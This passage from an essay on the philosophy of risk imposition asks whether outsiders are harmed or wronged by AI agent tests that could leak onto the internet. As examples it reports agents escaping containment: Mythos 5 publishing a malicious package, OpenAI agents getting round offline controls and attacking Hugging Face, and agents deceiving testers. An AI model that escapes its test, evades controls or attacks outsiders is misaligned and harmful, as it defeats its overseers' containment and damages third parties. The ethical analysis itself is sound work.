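An engineer who noticed the open connection halfway through a test would reason in the same way. She would naturally say "Stop, we shouldn't be running this" rather than "This was fine until I looked." Thomson's view therefore gives a clear complaint to the companies whose systems the models damaged. But her principle about harm gives no complaint to outsiders whom the agents never reached, because anyone who knew all the facts would have known that those outsiders would not be harmed.

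Zimmerman judges an act by the evidence available to the person acting. *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) discusses another of Thomson's cases, in which she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that it was permissible to turn on the stove and also that she ought not to have caused the death. Zimmerman replies that the two claims cannot both be true and rejects the second. As Littlejohn explains Zimmerman's position, people have a right not to be exposed to risks of harm by others, but no right against harm itself. On this view, testers with good evidence that their machines were offline would have violated nobody's rights, even when their agents broke into real companies.

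In Littlejohn's counterexample, Mustard cooks mushrooms for a neighbour, Plum, with good reason to think them safe, but they poison her. Another neighbour, White, is equally ill from food that had nothing to do with Mustard, and Mustard has enough medicine for only one of them. Littlejohn thinks Mustard has a stronger duty to help Plum. Zimmerman replies that White may deserve help just as much. Littlejohn points out that White would deserve help just as much if Mustard had poisoned Plum on purpose, yet Mustard's duty to Plum would then obviously be stronger. Similarly, an institute whose agent has broken into a firm despite every reasonable check seems to owe that firm more help than it owes a firm that criminals have hacked. So the facts can affect what testers owe afterwards, even if the evidence determines whether they should have run the test.

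According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman later answered Harry's case by counting as evidence only the justified beliefs that a person has actually formed. The reviewer objects that someone who borrows a book and forgets about it might then have no duty to return it. In AI tests, this definition would perversely let a team reduce its duties by not checking its network. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek avoids this problem by holding that people have a duty to take reasonable care to investigate the relevant facts before acting, within the limits of what they can find out, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. This is the better standard for testers. Under it, a team is at fault if a reasonable team would have confirmed that the machines were offline before telling an agent to break into things and it skipped that check, even if the machines were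 offline all along.

In the version of the invented test with a possible mistake, judging by the evidence can give a very different answer from judging by the facts. The expected loss is £10,000 on the institute's evidence, but £1 million if the connection is open. If the test's findings are worth £100,000, the test looks worth running on the evidence, even though it would be a terrible choice if the connection is open. Once somebody discovers the open connection, the evidence matches the facts, and the institute should stop the test on either view.

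### One run or a whole programme

Testers can make a programme look safer by judging each run separately. The chance of damage in one run of the thousand-run test is 1 in 20,000. If the institute ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, it can approve every run and still have a 4.9% chance of damaging a project. Expected-value calculations avoid this problem because expected losses add up. An expected loss of £10 per run is £10,000 over a thousand runs.

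How much caution is reasonable also depends on whether we consider one run or many. Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer might have to set the rule for a hundred such choices at once. Always choosing the certain rescue would save 100 people, while always taking the chance would save 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma argues that it would be unreasonably cautious for the designer to insist on the certain rescue.

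An institute that sets the rules for thousands of runs is in the designer's position. Suppose it runs the better version of the open test 100 times, on 100 different agents. Each test has about an 86% chance of making no difference, a 10% chance of doing more good than damage and a 4% chance of doing more damage than good. The whole programme has a 99% chance of harming at least one project, but it also has about a 98% chance of a net gain, and its average result is a gain of £2 million. An institute that looked only at single tests might turn down a programme that is very likely to prevent more damage than it causes.

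This argument works only if the risks are independent and the institute knows roughly how large they are. The risks are independent in Thoma's examples but were not in Irregular's environment. Suppose the institute runs all 100 tests in one environment, which has a 1 in 100 chance of an undetected open connection. The expected loss is still £1 million, but there is now a 99% chance of no damage and a 1% chance of a fault with an expected 500 cases of damage, costing £100 million. Repeating the tests does not average out that risk, so the institute still has reason to be cautious.

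Even if the risks are independent, the owner of one software project has little reason to judge the tests as the institute does. Across 100 of the original tests, an average project has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being damaged. But if one project shares its name with the fictional target every time and attracts half of the agents' acts, it has about a 92% chance of being damaged at least once. The programme still has an expected net benefit of £2 million, so on the expected-outcome account the institute may go ahead with it.

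## Whether being put at risk is itself a harm

On the strict outcome-based account, a test wrongs only the people it leaves worse off. Several philosophers think exposure to a risk is itself a harm. If they are right, the thousand-run test leaves the owners of all 100,000 software projects worse off, even if the agent never damages anything. Someone who accepts the strict account could then conclude that the test wronged all of these owners.

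### What the view would explain

Whether risk is a harm matters in law. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, observe that courts and scholars often treat harm as a general requirement of tort law, the branch of law under which people sue for wrongful losses. Rowe points out that if risks were harms, many more acts would call for compensation. A firm could then sue a tester whose agent tried and failed to get into its server. By contrast, Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, concludes that if liability requires harm, imposing a risk, understood as a frequency, should be neither a tort nor a crime.

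Whether exposure to risk is a harm also matters to what the state may forbid. On one reading of John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the state may restrict only conduct that would harm others. A rule against reckless tests forbids some that would have hurt nobody, and the principle would clearly allow the rule if exposure were a harm. But preventing future accidents seems reason enough for the rule even if exposure is not a harm.

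Self-defence raises a similar puzzle. Defensive force has to be proportionate to the harm it prevents. If the chamber is empty, someone who tackles the roulette player prevents no injury, yet the tackle is surely permissible. Those who think being put at risk is itself a harm can say that the tackle prevents that harm. A simpler explanation is that the tackler cannot see into the chamber and is preventing a one-in-six chance of death.

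So the harm view would make the most difference to liability, since courts decide after the event, when everyone knows that nothing happened. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013) notes that more and more courts allow patients to sue for the "loss of a chance" of recovery, and takes this as a sign that the intuition behind the view is deep-rooted. But those patients have typically failed to recover, so we can learn little from their cases about people who suffered nothing.

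Defenders of the view mostly follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined harm as a setback to an interest, meaning something in which a person has a stake, such as health or freedom from coercion. Having an interest set back is much the same as being worse off than one would have been, provided the interest is part of what makes a life go well. Defenders disagree about which interest a pure risk could set back.

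### A preference not to be at risk

Finkelstein (2003) gives the simplest answer in *Is Risk a Harm?* As Rowe explains the argument, being put at risk is a harm because people prefer not to face a chance of harm, and thwarting a preference makes a person worse off. This would explain how a risk could harm someone who never hears of it. If a woman wants nobody to read her diary and her brother reads it, he has thwarted her preference even if she never finds out.

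The legal philosopher Stephen Perry, among others, argues that this account faces a dilemma. If people's actual preferences count, some people will not mind a risk, since people can prefer almost anything, and it will not harm them. Actual preferences can also be mistaken, as when someone with an undiscovered cherry allergy wants a slice of cherry pie. If the preferences that count are instead those people would have if they knew all the facts, they would also know how the risk was going to turn out. A maintainer who knew that the agent would wreck the project would object to the damage rather than to the risk, and one who knew that it wouldn't would have nothing to object to.

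The philosopher Joseph Bowen also rejects the harm view, but thinks this dilemma does not refute it. The theory that wellbeing depends on what people want implies that a risk does not harm someone who doesn't mind it, and many people hold the theory for that reason. The theory can also explain the pie case, because eating the pie satisfies one desire and frustrates many others. As for full information, Bowen distinguishes knowing everything about a situation from knowing how it will end. If the allergy causes a reaction only half the time, the eater can know this without knowing whether the next slice will cause one. Similarly, a maintainer could know everything about a test's set-up and the agent's past behaviour, and still prefer not to be exposed to the test.

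Bowen's own objection is that people want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid harm, and frustrating such a derivative desire does not seem to make anyone worse off. Similarly, a skier who hopes for snow, gets it and then never goes skiing is no better off for the snow. Or suppose two people each want an apple and get one, but one of them needed a ladder to reach it, and so wanted and got a ladder too. If satisfying any desire made someone better off, the person with the ladder would be better off than the other, which is absurd.

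Bowen tests whether anyone wants to avoid risk for its own sake by imagining someone who is certain to be compensated so well for a harm that she doesn't care whether it happens. It would be odd for her to still want to avoid the risk, leaving aside anxiety and other side effects. A maintainer with equally generous insurance might still object to an AI test, but most likely because nobody asked for permission. That reason would be just as good if the test carried no risk.

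Perhaps a few people do want to avoid risk for its own sake. Bowen replies that the harm view would then protect only them, whereas playing Russian roulette on a sleeper matters whatever the sleeper's reasons for not wanting to be shot at. This shows that thwarted preferences can't be the whole explanation, but not that they never harm anyone. *Undesirably risky affairs* (Zhou 2024) defends a version of the preference account on which people exposed to unwanted risks *can* suffer harm. That limited claim is compatible with Bowen's reply, but the skier and ladder examples still have to be answered.

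### The loss of safe options

*The Moral Significance of Risking* (Oberdiek, 2012) argues instead that putting people at risk can reduce their autonomy, because autonomy requires a range of acceptable options. Someone who lays a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody steps in it. Oberdiek says the same about a bullet that just misses a person who never notices it. One step to the side would have been fatal, so for that moment the person had fewer safe ways to move.

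The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was rather like a trap. While it was in the public registry, a programmer who installed it without checking would have run hostile code. But a programmer who had no use for the package lost no option worth having. Oberdiek concedes the same about a real trap in a remote forest, which does not reduce the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city.

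Most outsiders did not face even a trap. A maintainer whom the agent could have approached, but didn't, had the same safe options throughout the test. Bowen explains the difference with a case in which someone secretly locks one of two doors and the chooser happens to take the other. If autonomy requires a range of options, the locked door reduced the chooser's autonomy. The open door leads to a second pair of doors, both unlocked. The locked door might have kept the chooser from this second choice, but it did not. Likewise, the roulette player risks ending all the sleeper's future choices without removing any of them. The sleeper faced a risk of losing autonomy, so the question is again whether a risk of losing something is itself a loss.

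Anthony Sebok objects in his Jotwell review that once the hammer has fallen on an empty chamber, the victim has the same options as before. Oberdiek could reply that the victim still lost options for a moment. If someone locks a sleeper's bedroom door for a minute, the sleeper is less free during that minute. But losing a few options for a few seconds would be a trivial harm, and playing Russian roulette on someone is not trivial.

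The account is also hard to apply to people who have little or no autonomy to lose. Placani imagines someone firing at a person in a coma, and Bowen makes a similar point about babies. Nobody thinks shooting at them matters less just because they weren't choosing between options. Even when the target is an ordinary adult, Placani finds it odd to explain what is wrong with being shot at by saying that stepping to the left was unsafe.

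### Being treated as a target

Placani herself proposes that some risks set back a person's interest in dignity, which is an interest in having others respect one's equal moral worth. In her example, a woman takes aim at her mother from a distance, intending to kill her, and a passing car blocks the shot. Placani holds that the mother is already worse off because her daughter has made her a target. Her account applies to the person in a coma, and it does not depend on a derivative desire to avoid injury.

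Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, seems to disagree. He separates core interests, such as health and life, from interests that exist to protect them. A person's interest in not being put at risk of injury by others protects her interest in not being injured, and Perry thinks that setting back the protective interest is not by itself a harm. Placani objects that Perry assumes from the start that risks do not affect core interests. But Perry assumes this only to isolate the question, and he has just allowed that a risk can also subject someone to indignity. Their views are therefore closer than Placani suggests, though they still disagree about whether the indignity comes from the risk.

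Rowe argues that the affront of being put at risk does not make the risk itself a harm. Suppose Beth points a revolver at Adam, who is sitting on a park bench, meaning to kill him. She thinks one chamber holds a live round, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. Her act affronts Adam just as much as it would with a real bullet, although he is in no objective danger. If the affront harms him, it does so without any objective risk. Bowen adds that Placani has the explanation backwards. On Bowen's view, exposing people to danger is disrespectful because we already owe it to them not to, so the disrespect does not explain why we owe it.

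Placani's argument also fits AI tests poorly, because she confines it to people who impose a risk in order to cause harm. That excludes even her own example, a drag-race organiser who puts obstacles on the track to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. It also excludes testers who tell an agent to attack a fictional company, since they don't want it to hurt a real one. Placani allows that reckless and negligent risks may damage dignity too, but does not say which ones do. The best candidate would be a team that knows its agent can reach strangers and doesn't care. A team that has good reason to believe its machines are offline shows strangers no disrespect, even if it is wrong.

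It is doubtful whether an AI system's aims can deny anyone's moral worth, even when it picks a target, as Mythos 5 did when it directed malicious code at a particular open-source project. People the agent never approached were not its targets anyway. A company has no human dignity to damage, although its owners and employees do.

### Whether a chance can set anything back

Rowe's general reason for denying that risks are harms is that they cannot interfere with anyone's interests. This reasoning is easiest to see with evidence-relative risk. On Beth's evidence, Adam has a one-in-six chance of dying, but the blank will leave him unhurt if the revolver goes off. The one-in-six chance is a fact about what Beth can reasonably believe, and her beliefs do not affect him. Similarly, an institute may reasonably think there is a 1 in 100 chance that it has left a connection open. If the connection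 is closed, the institute's estimate has no effect on a maintainer in another country.

Objective chance needs a separate argument. Rowe imagines that Beth builds a lottery machine with twenty balls and connects it to a gun that points at Adam and fires if ball 13 comes out. The risk could harm Adam only while the balls are tumbling, because there is no risk until Beth turns the machine on, and the outcome is settled once a ball comes out. But suppose someone who knows every relevant cause can predict that ball 13 will stay in. A guardian of Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to have the machine switched off, but would have a reason to pay if the risk itself were harming Adam.

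The guardian example is more persuasive than the general claim about interference. The diary case suggests that someone can thwart a person's preference without affecting that person, so Finkelstein could deny that harm requires interference. It is harder to explain why a guardian should pay to remove a risk that is certain not to materialize. One could answer that no such prediction is possible if the process is truly random, since Rowe assumes that objective chances can exist even in a world where every event has a prior cause. But then whether a test harmed anyone might depend on where the agent's random numbers came from. It is hard to believe that an agent drawing them from a predictable formula might harm nobody while one that behaved in the same way but drew them from a quantum device harmed thousands.

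### How large the harm would be

If exposure to a risk is itself a harm, a higher risk should be a bigger harm. Bowen argues that this creates a problem when the risk comes true. Suppose one person faces a 50% chance of an electric shock, another faces a 25% chance of the same shock, and both get it. The shock is a harm of 100 units. If we measure the harm of exposure by multiplying the size of the harm by its chance, the first person suffers 150 units of harm in total and the second suffers 125.

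| | 50% chance of the shock | 25% chance of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of exposure alone | 50 | 25 |
| Exposure and shock added together | 150 | 125 |
| Further harm from the shock if the total stays at 100 | 50 | 75 |

Most people would say that the two victims suffered equally. On the view in the second row, they did not, and this would have odd results for compensation. In the version of the thousand-run test where one project shares its name with the fictional target, that project has a 1 in 40 chance of losing £200,000, so its exposure would count as a harm of £5,000. Each other project's exposure would count as a harm of about 5 pence. If the agent damaged the project with the shared name and one of the others, the testers would owe the first £205,000 and the second about £200,000.05 for identical damage.

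Finkelstein and Placani avoid this by saying the final harm absorbs the harm of exposure. Placani compares the exposure to a seed that becomes part of the plant that grows from it. Both victims then suffer 100 in total, but as the last row of the table shows, the shock itself adds less harm for the person who was in more danger. Bowen finds this implausible and sees no principled reason why the harm of exposure should last only if the shock never comes. A defender could accept the last row by arguing that the person in more danger had already lost more. It would still be strange to say that the same shock harms someone less because it was more likely.

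Absorption does little to prevent another kind of double counting. In the original thousand-run test, each of the 100,000 projects has an expected loss of 10 pence, or £10,000 in all. If exposure is itself a harm of that size, the test is certain to do £10,000 of harm in addition to an average of £10,000 in damage. If opening the connection brings £15,000 in benefits, counting exposure as a harm changes an expected gain of £5,000 into an expected loss of £5,000, although the agent is no more likely to damage anything. Absorption would remove only the 10 pence for each project that the agent damages.

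On this measure, the harm view would give most outsiders little to complain about, since a court would be unlikely to hear a claim for 10 pence. The project with the shared name could claim £5,000, which is worth arguing over, but it is also the only project the agent is reasonably likely to attack.

### Two software maintainers

Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes the claim that being at risk is in itself a loss of wellbeing from the claim that risk has harmful consequences, such as distress. Maheshwari rejects the first as an account of why risks are wrong, because neither thwarted preferences nor lost autonomy shows that risk is in itself harmful. The second claim holds, but only in a narrow range of cases.

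It is very hard to show that a test harmed a maintainer whose project the agent could have attacked but never approached, and who never hears of the test. The maintainer suffered no consequences and lost no safe options, and nobody targeted the project. That leaves the preference account, on which the test harmed the maintainer only if the maintainer wanted to avoid the risk for its own sake.

The maintainer who had to deal with Mythos 5's malicious code in AISI's evaluation did suffer a small harm, in lost time. But the time lost is a poor measure of the risk. A harmless but useless contribution with equally persistent supporters would have taken about as long to deal with. A quicker maintainer might have rejected the malicious code in five minutes, although it would have been just as dangerous to the software's users.

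Some of the work, such as searching the rest of the project for tampering, might be a response to the danger itself. Under Maheshwari's claim about consequences, that work can count as harm done by the risk, but only the person who did it has a complaint. The project's users had more to lose from the code, but they did no extra work and, if they never heard about the danger, knew of no reason to worry.

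If those users have a complaint, it probably doesn't rest on harm. Perry allows for such a complaint, because he thinks an interest can ground a right even when setting it back is not a harm. His example is a promise to turn a pirouette at a certain time. If the person who made the promise breaks it, and the other person wasn't relying on it and never finds out, nobody is worse off, but breaking it still violated the other person's right.

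## Whether people can be wronged by a risk that does not harm them

Perry's broken promise shows that someone can breach a duty to another person without leaving that person worse off. But the promise created that duty, and nobody had promised the owners of 100,000 software projects anything. If a test wrongs the people it endangers but doesn't harm, they must already have some right against the tester. The obvious candidate is a right not to be put at risk by others.

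Such a right would be unusual. In *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, Bowen says harmless wrongs are a serious problem for most theories of rights, especially the interest theory, which holds that rights necessarily protect their holder's wellbeing. The roulette player never affected the sleeper's wellbeing, so it is hard to say what the right protected. One could reply that a right can protect someone even when no harm occurs, just as a lock protects a house on nights when no burglar comes. That seems fair, but it doesn't tell us which risks the right covers.

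### A right against every risk

Thomson imagines a landowner who, while clearing his land, throws a log onto the public highway without caring where it lands. A man who walks that way to work every morning sees the log in time and doesn't trip. Thomson thinks the landowner acted wrongly, but she doesn't rely on a right against risk to explain why, though such a right would explain it simply. If the right covered every risk, the landowner would have infringed a right of everyone who could have tripped over the log, including a man who was in Hong Kong that day but might have changed his plans and flown in.

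She also doubts that it would help if the right covered only high risks. It is unclear how high a risk would have to be, and the walker faced no single harm whose chance anyone could measure, since he might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck. AI tests raise the same problem. An agent that gets into a small firm's server might read one file, delete an account or leak every password, and these harms differ in likelihood and severity.

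Thomson explains the roulette case without appealing to the sleeper's rights. On her account, the shooter acted wrongly by imposing a high risk without justification. One log creates too small a risk for that explanation, so she appeals to the law against dumping, which exists partly because the danger would grow sharply if everyone could do it. If the town had set aside that stretch of road for dumping, the landowner would have done nothing wrong, even though the same man chose to walk there every day. By this reasoning, a badly contained AI test could be wrong because it breaks a rule that protects everybody, without wronging any particular outsider.

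McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that a right against risk explains more. A person's consent can make it permissible to endanger them, other people may use force to stop some dangerous acts, and states may punish those acts, all of which is typical of rights. People ought not to be rude either, but nobody may use force to prevent rudeness. McCarthy's explanation is that the roulette shooter infringes someone's right without justification. Thomson could answer that whoever tackles the shooter is protecting the sleeper's right not to be killed. This explains why the tackle is permissible, but it does less to explain why a sleeper who learned of the roulette a week later would feel personally wronged.

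### Toast, revolvers and a poisoned river

Nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk. If every such risk infringes a right, and infringing a right is never permissible, then nearly everything people do is forbidden. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, a man who makes toast creates a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour, so even making toast would be forbidden.

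Smith gives two cases in which a risk threshold fails. Suppose people have a right only against risks above 1 in 500,000. This seems to solve the problem, because the risk from the toast is far below the threshold and the risk from ordinary Russian roulette is far above it.

In the first, the shooter picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which is loaded, with a single bullet. The chance of killing the sleeper is 1 in 600,000, just under the threshold, so the shooter infringes no right. But Smith's three signs of a right are all still present, however many revolvers are added. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because enough extra revolvers would make the game less likely to kill than the toaster.

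McCarthy adapted the second case from earlier work. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. He can dump it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, or in a river with a million people downstream. With Smith's figures, the options compare as follows.

| | Pond | River |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance that somebody comes to harm | 0.1% | 63% |
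| Expected number of victims | 0.001 | 1 |
| Rights infringed, with a threshold of 1 in 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The 63% is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, assuming the risks are independent. (Smith gives about 64%.) The threshold therefore favours the river, even though the river should produce a thousand times as many victims on average. Under it, anyone could avoid infringing rights by spreading a danger thinly over enough people, as an AI test on the open internet does.

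### Whether rights can give way to toast

McCarthy's solution is to keep the right against every risk but deny that infringing a right is always wrong, as the case of the life-saving drug suggests. Whether an infringement is permissible depends on how much good it does and how much it burdens the right-holder. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by its expected harm.

This produces a sliding scale of justification. Ordinary driving needs little. Speeding needs more, such as a critically injured passenger who has to reach a hospital. No benefit would normally justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without consent. On this account, dumping the chemical in the river is also worse than dumping it in the pond, because it infringes a million rights instead of one.

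But on this view, the man with the toaster infringes his neighbours' rights every morning, and his preference for toast over bread justifies it. Critics say that this trivialises rights, because it is hard to see why anyone should care about having a right that can give way to such a small preference. McCarthy suspects that discomfort with this result is left over from the mistaken idea that rights are absolute, and adds that people probably take risks too lightly anyway. Smith replies that one can reject absolute rights and still think that a small pleasure never justifies infringing a right.

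Trivial infringements may be less strange than Smith suggests. If the wind blows a woman's hat onto her neighbour's lawn, she may take two steps onto the grass to get it, and the neighbour still owns the lawn. The cheapening objection is therefore not decisive.

McCarthy has more trouble explaining why low-chance roulette is worse than toast. In one of McCarthy's own examples, a man takes a drive every Sunday for pleasure, which imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on someone who lives near the road. He would get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on that person with a million-chamber gun. The burden and the benefit are the same in both cases, but only the drive seems permissible. McCarthy suggests that the difference may lie in the man's intentions, since endangering someone is the point of roulette and only a side effect of driving.

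Smith tests this with two more toaster cases. In the first, the man's toaster is broken, and a stranger offers to make him a slice of toast if he plays low-chance roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, not to endanger anyone, but accepting would be about as bad as playing for the thrill. In the second, a man doesn't want toast and switches on his toaster purely to expose his neighbour to a tiny risk of fire. His motive is nasty, but if the neighbour broke his fingers to stop him, we would quickly come to sympathise with the toaster's owner.

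The stranger's offer shows that someone can wrong others by endangering them purely as a side effect of getting something else. This matters for AI tests because testers almost never intend to endanger outsiders. If intention made the difference, nearly every test would be like the toast case and wrong no one.

### How abnormal the harm would be

Smith proposes a different measure of risk, based on how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. If the man's toast led to his neighbour's death, people would want to know whether the wiring was faulty, whether something flammable was near the toaster, and why nobody put the fire out. If the sleeper died in a game of roulette, no such explanation would be needed, however many revolvers there were, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and was as likely to be in that one as in any other. Similarly, a particular set of winning lottery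 numbers needs no special explanation, although the odds against it were enormous.

On Smith's account, an outcome of an act is abnormal to the extent that it needs explaining by something other than the act. Smith ranks the ways the world could go from most to least normal. If another person is harmed in some of the most normal ones in which someone does the act, the harm has an abnormality of zero and the risk is as high as it can be. Smith argues that people have a right that others not act in ways that could harm them without something sufficiently abnormal happening. Every version of roulette infringes this right, but making toast does not.

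"Normal" here does not mean customary. Robert Nozick suggested that activities such as driving and mining differ from roulette because they have social value and are a normal part of people's lives. Smith objects that making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that a town with a cherished tradition of low-chance roulette would still be doing something terrible. By the same reasoning, testers can't defend a dangerous set-up by pointing out that the whole industry uses it.

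This measure also removes the advantage of spreading a risk. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to fall ill, then there must be some particular person for whom it would be normal. If everyone is equally exposed, it would be normal for each of them. So if the amount of poison that people swallow naturally varies, and some of those amounts are harmful, dumping the poison in the river infringes a million rights.

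Smith's account has a drawback, though. Suppose the river runs through private land behind a high fence, and people fall ill only if they trespass by climbing over. Each illness would then need a special explanation. If each illness would be abnormal enough, the man infringes nobody's rights by using the river, even if so many people live downstream that there is still a 64% chance that one of them gets in and falls ill. Smith accepts this and says that anyone who thinks the river is always worse will have to appeal to something besides rights. Part of Smith's reason is that the polluter would not be fully responsible for an illness that depended on a trespasser's own choices.

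### Whether it was normal for an agent to leave its test

Testers can usefully apply Smith's measure by asking whether it would need a special explanation if an agent left the test and damaged somebody's systems. The answer differs among the three kinds of escape in 2026, and it has changed for at least one of them.

AISI left the connection open on purpose, so no equipment had to fail, and all that remained to explain was why an agent would use the connection against outsiders. Before July 2026, most testers would probably have wanted an explanation, and AISI had judged open access acceptable with earlier models. The surprise wore off quickly. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) covered two sets of disclosures made on a single day in August. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) said such incidents could continue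 to be common. Two days later, the headline of *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described agents as going rogue "again".

Frequency alone does not make an event normal in Smith's sense, because a frequent event can still need a special explanation. Pipes burst every winter, and a plumber still looks for the cause each time. The agents' behavior when nothing had gone wrong with them is better evidence. Mythos 5, for instance, was usually willing to take a severely harmful action in Anthropic's simulated exercise. If testers leave a way out open and tell an agent like that to get in by any method, they shouldn't need a special explanation when it gets out. The last step to actual harm wouldn't need one either, since it is ordinary for a busy volunteer to miss malicious code.

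Whether harm to outsiders was already a normal outcome of some tests before July depends on whether normality is a matter of the facts or of the evidence that testers had. If it depends on the facts, such harm was already normal and testers had failed to notice, since Mythos 5 did not change when AISI published its report, and one of the intrusions that Anthropic later found dates from January. If it depends on the evidence, harm became normal only as the reports came out. The evidence seems the better guide to what a tester should have done in June, but since August both views have led to the same conclusion for similar models with an open connection.

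Irregular's tests are more like the toaster. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, describes the firm's job as building fake networks where AI models can hack without hurting anyone, so a live connection needs explaining, as faulty wiring does. But Smith acknowledges that the size of a risk can depend on how much we include in describing the act. It would be abnormal for an agent to reach a real company from "a sealed test network", but quite normal from "a machine with a live connection". The fairest description probably includes whatever a careful tester would have found. If nobody had checked the network, an open connection would need little explanation.

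OpenAI's agents, which got round the controls meant to keep them offline and then attacked Hugging Face, resemble the people who climb the fence in Smith's case. A successful escape from good controls needed explaining in July, and it will need less explaining as models become more capable. But the comparison fails in one respect, because the people who fall ill in Smith's case climbed the fence themselves and so share the responsibility, while Hugging Face had no part in the escape of agents that OpenAI had set to work.

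### Power over what others are exposed to

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, explain the wrong in terms of who decides. One of their main cases is a test of AI on people who had not agreed to it. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's experimental self-driving cars, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose family complained that nobody had asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test".

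Maheshwari and Nyholm think this complaint is about domination. The idea comes from republican political theory, which holds that people are unfree when they are subject to someone else's will. An enslaved man whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a power arbitrary when those subject to it do not control how its holder uses it, so that the holder can use it at will and with impunity.

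By this standard, a risk is dominating when the person who imposes it has arbitrary power over the person exposed, who depends on that power and cannot easily escape. The companies in Arizona had moved there partly to avoid stricter rules in states such as California, and neither they nor the state had to consult residents. The relationship need not last long or be unequal in other respects. A drunk driver briefly dominates another driver, who could have done the same in return. Rahul Kumar, who asks whether people can justify their acts to each person affected, describes such a driver as taking someone's life in his hands, and domination is one way to explain what is wrong with that.

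This complaint fits outsiders to AI tests quite well. The owner of a small firm can't find out which tests are running, can't leave the internet without closing the business, and has no say in how testers contain their agents. The complaint is about the testers' power over the owner, so it holds even if nothing happens. Unlike Oberdiek's claim about lost options, it doesn't depend on the test having removed a safe option.

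Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, apply the idea by asking who decides on a risk, who benefits from it and who is exposed to it. A robotaxi's passengers depend on its developer, but the developer doesn't dominate them, because they chose to ride and can hold it to account. Pedestrians and other drivers did not choose to be exposed, and beyond traffic law they have little control over what the developer does. When a company tests its own model, it both decides and benefits, while outsiders bear the risk. Douglas and colleagues warn that decision-makers in that position may take more risks than they otherwise would. A government institute has less to gain, and the people it exposes may share in the benefits if the tests make software safer, but they still depend on its decisions.

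Douglas and colleagues say that laws and the decision-maker's own responsibilities can keep this dependence from turning into domination. They are right about laws, at least where somebody enforces them, but responsibilities that only the tester enforces are not enough, since a kind master may take his duties seriously and still dominate the people under him.

Some critics find the domination account too broad, because people who play frisbee in a park also expose strangers to risks without asking. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the domination there is slight and that other considerations outweigh it. The account may also be too narrow to explain why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a sleeping dog, since Pettit's ideal of freedom is meant for adult humans. Maheshwari and Nyholm allow that some risks are wrong for other reasons. That reply is awkward, because playing roulette on the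 dog seems wrong for largely the same reason as playing it on the dog's sleeping owner.

A more damaging problem is that domination depends on power, and the amount of power can stay the same while the danger changes. An institute that can open its connection whenever it likes still has that power in a week when it runs only sealed tests. If outsiders have a complaint about the power, they have it that week too, and it is unclear what an open test adds. Maheshwari and Nyholm could say that using the power deepens the domination, as they do about an employer who controls a worker's pay and then also endangers the worker's health. But the institute has the same power over a project facing a 1 in 40 chance of damage as over one facing a 1 in 4 million chance, and the people in the first project surely have more to object to. Outsiders may well have a good complaint about unchecked power, but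 it seems to be separate from the complaint about risk.

### Risking something that would be wrong to do

Most people would say it was wrong to pull the trigger because the shooter could have killed the sleeper. Several philosophers agree and think this explanation does not depend on the risk itself being bad.

Parr and Slavny (2019), in *What's Wrong with Risk?*, observe that if it is wrong to do something, it is sometimes wrong to risk doing it. This is plausible whatever the reason the act is wrong, which suggests that the same reason makes it wrong to risk the act. Their account, as Maheshwari quotes it, is that when risking an act is wrong, it is wrong because it raises the probability of the facts that would make the act itself wrong. On this account, playing Russian roulette on someone is wrong because it raises the probability of a death. Parr and Slavny also argue that explanations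 based on harm or lost autonomy fail in a deterministic world, where earlier events settle everything that happens, though playing Russian roulette on people would presumably still be wrong there.

Maheshwari thinks they are nearly right but that not every wrong-making fact works through probabilities. Suppose that killing is wrong partly because of the killer's intention. Someone who plays Russian roulette for fun doesn't intend to kill, and playing doesn't make that intention any more likely. If the shooter does intend to kill, that intention makes the act wrong directly. Maheshwari therefore proposes that when it is wrong to risk killing someone, it is wrong because killing is wrong.

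Thomson had raised a difficulty for explanations like this. If the gun doesn't fire, the shooter hasn't harmed anyone, so no harm can explain why the act infringed a right. Maheshwari replies that the explanation doesn't need the particular fact that this shooter harmed this sleeper. It needs only the general fact that killing is wrong, which is true even if nobody is killed. That general fact also covers a shooter who unknowingly uses a fake gun, which poses no objective danger to anyone.

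The account suits AI tests better than the others do because it applies to any wrong an agent might do, including wrongs that leave nobody worse off. If it is wrong to break into a stranger's server and read the files, even when the owner loses nothing, it can be wrong to run a test that might lead to this. The same holds for lying to a maintainer under an invented name. Someone who counts only the risk of damage will therefore underestimate what outsiders have reason to object to.

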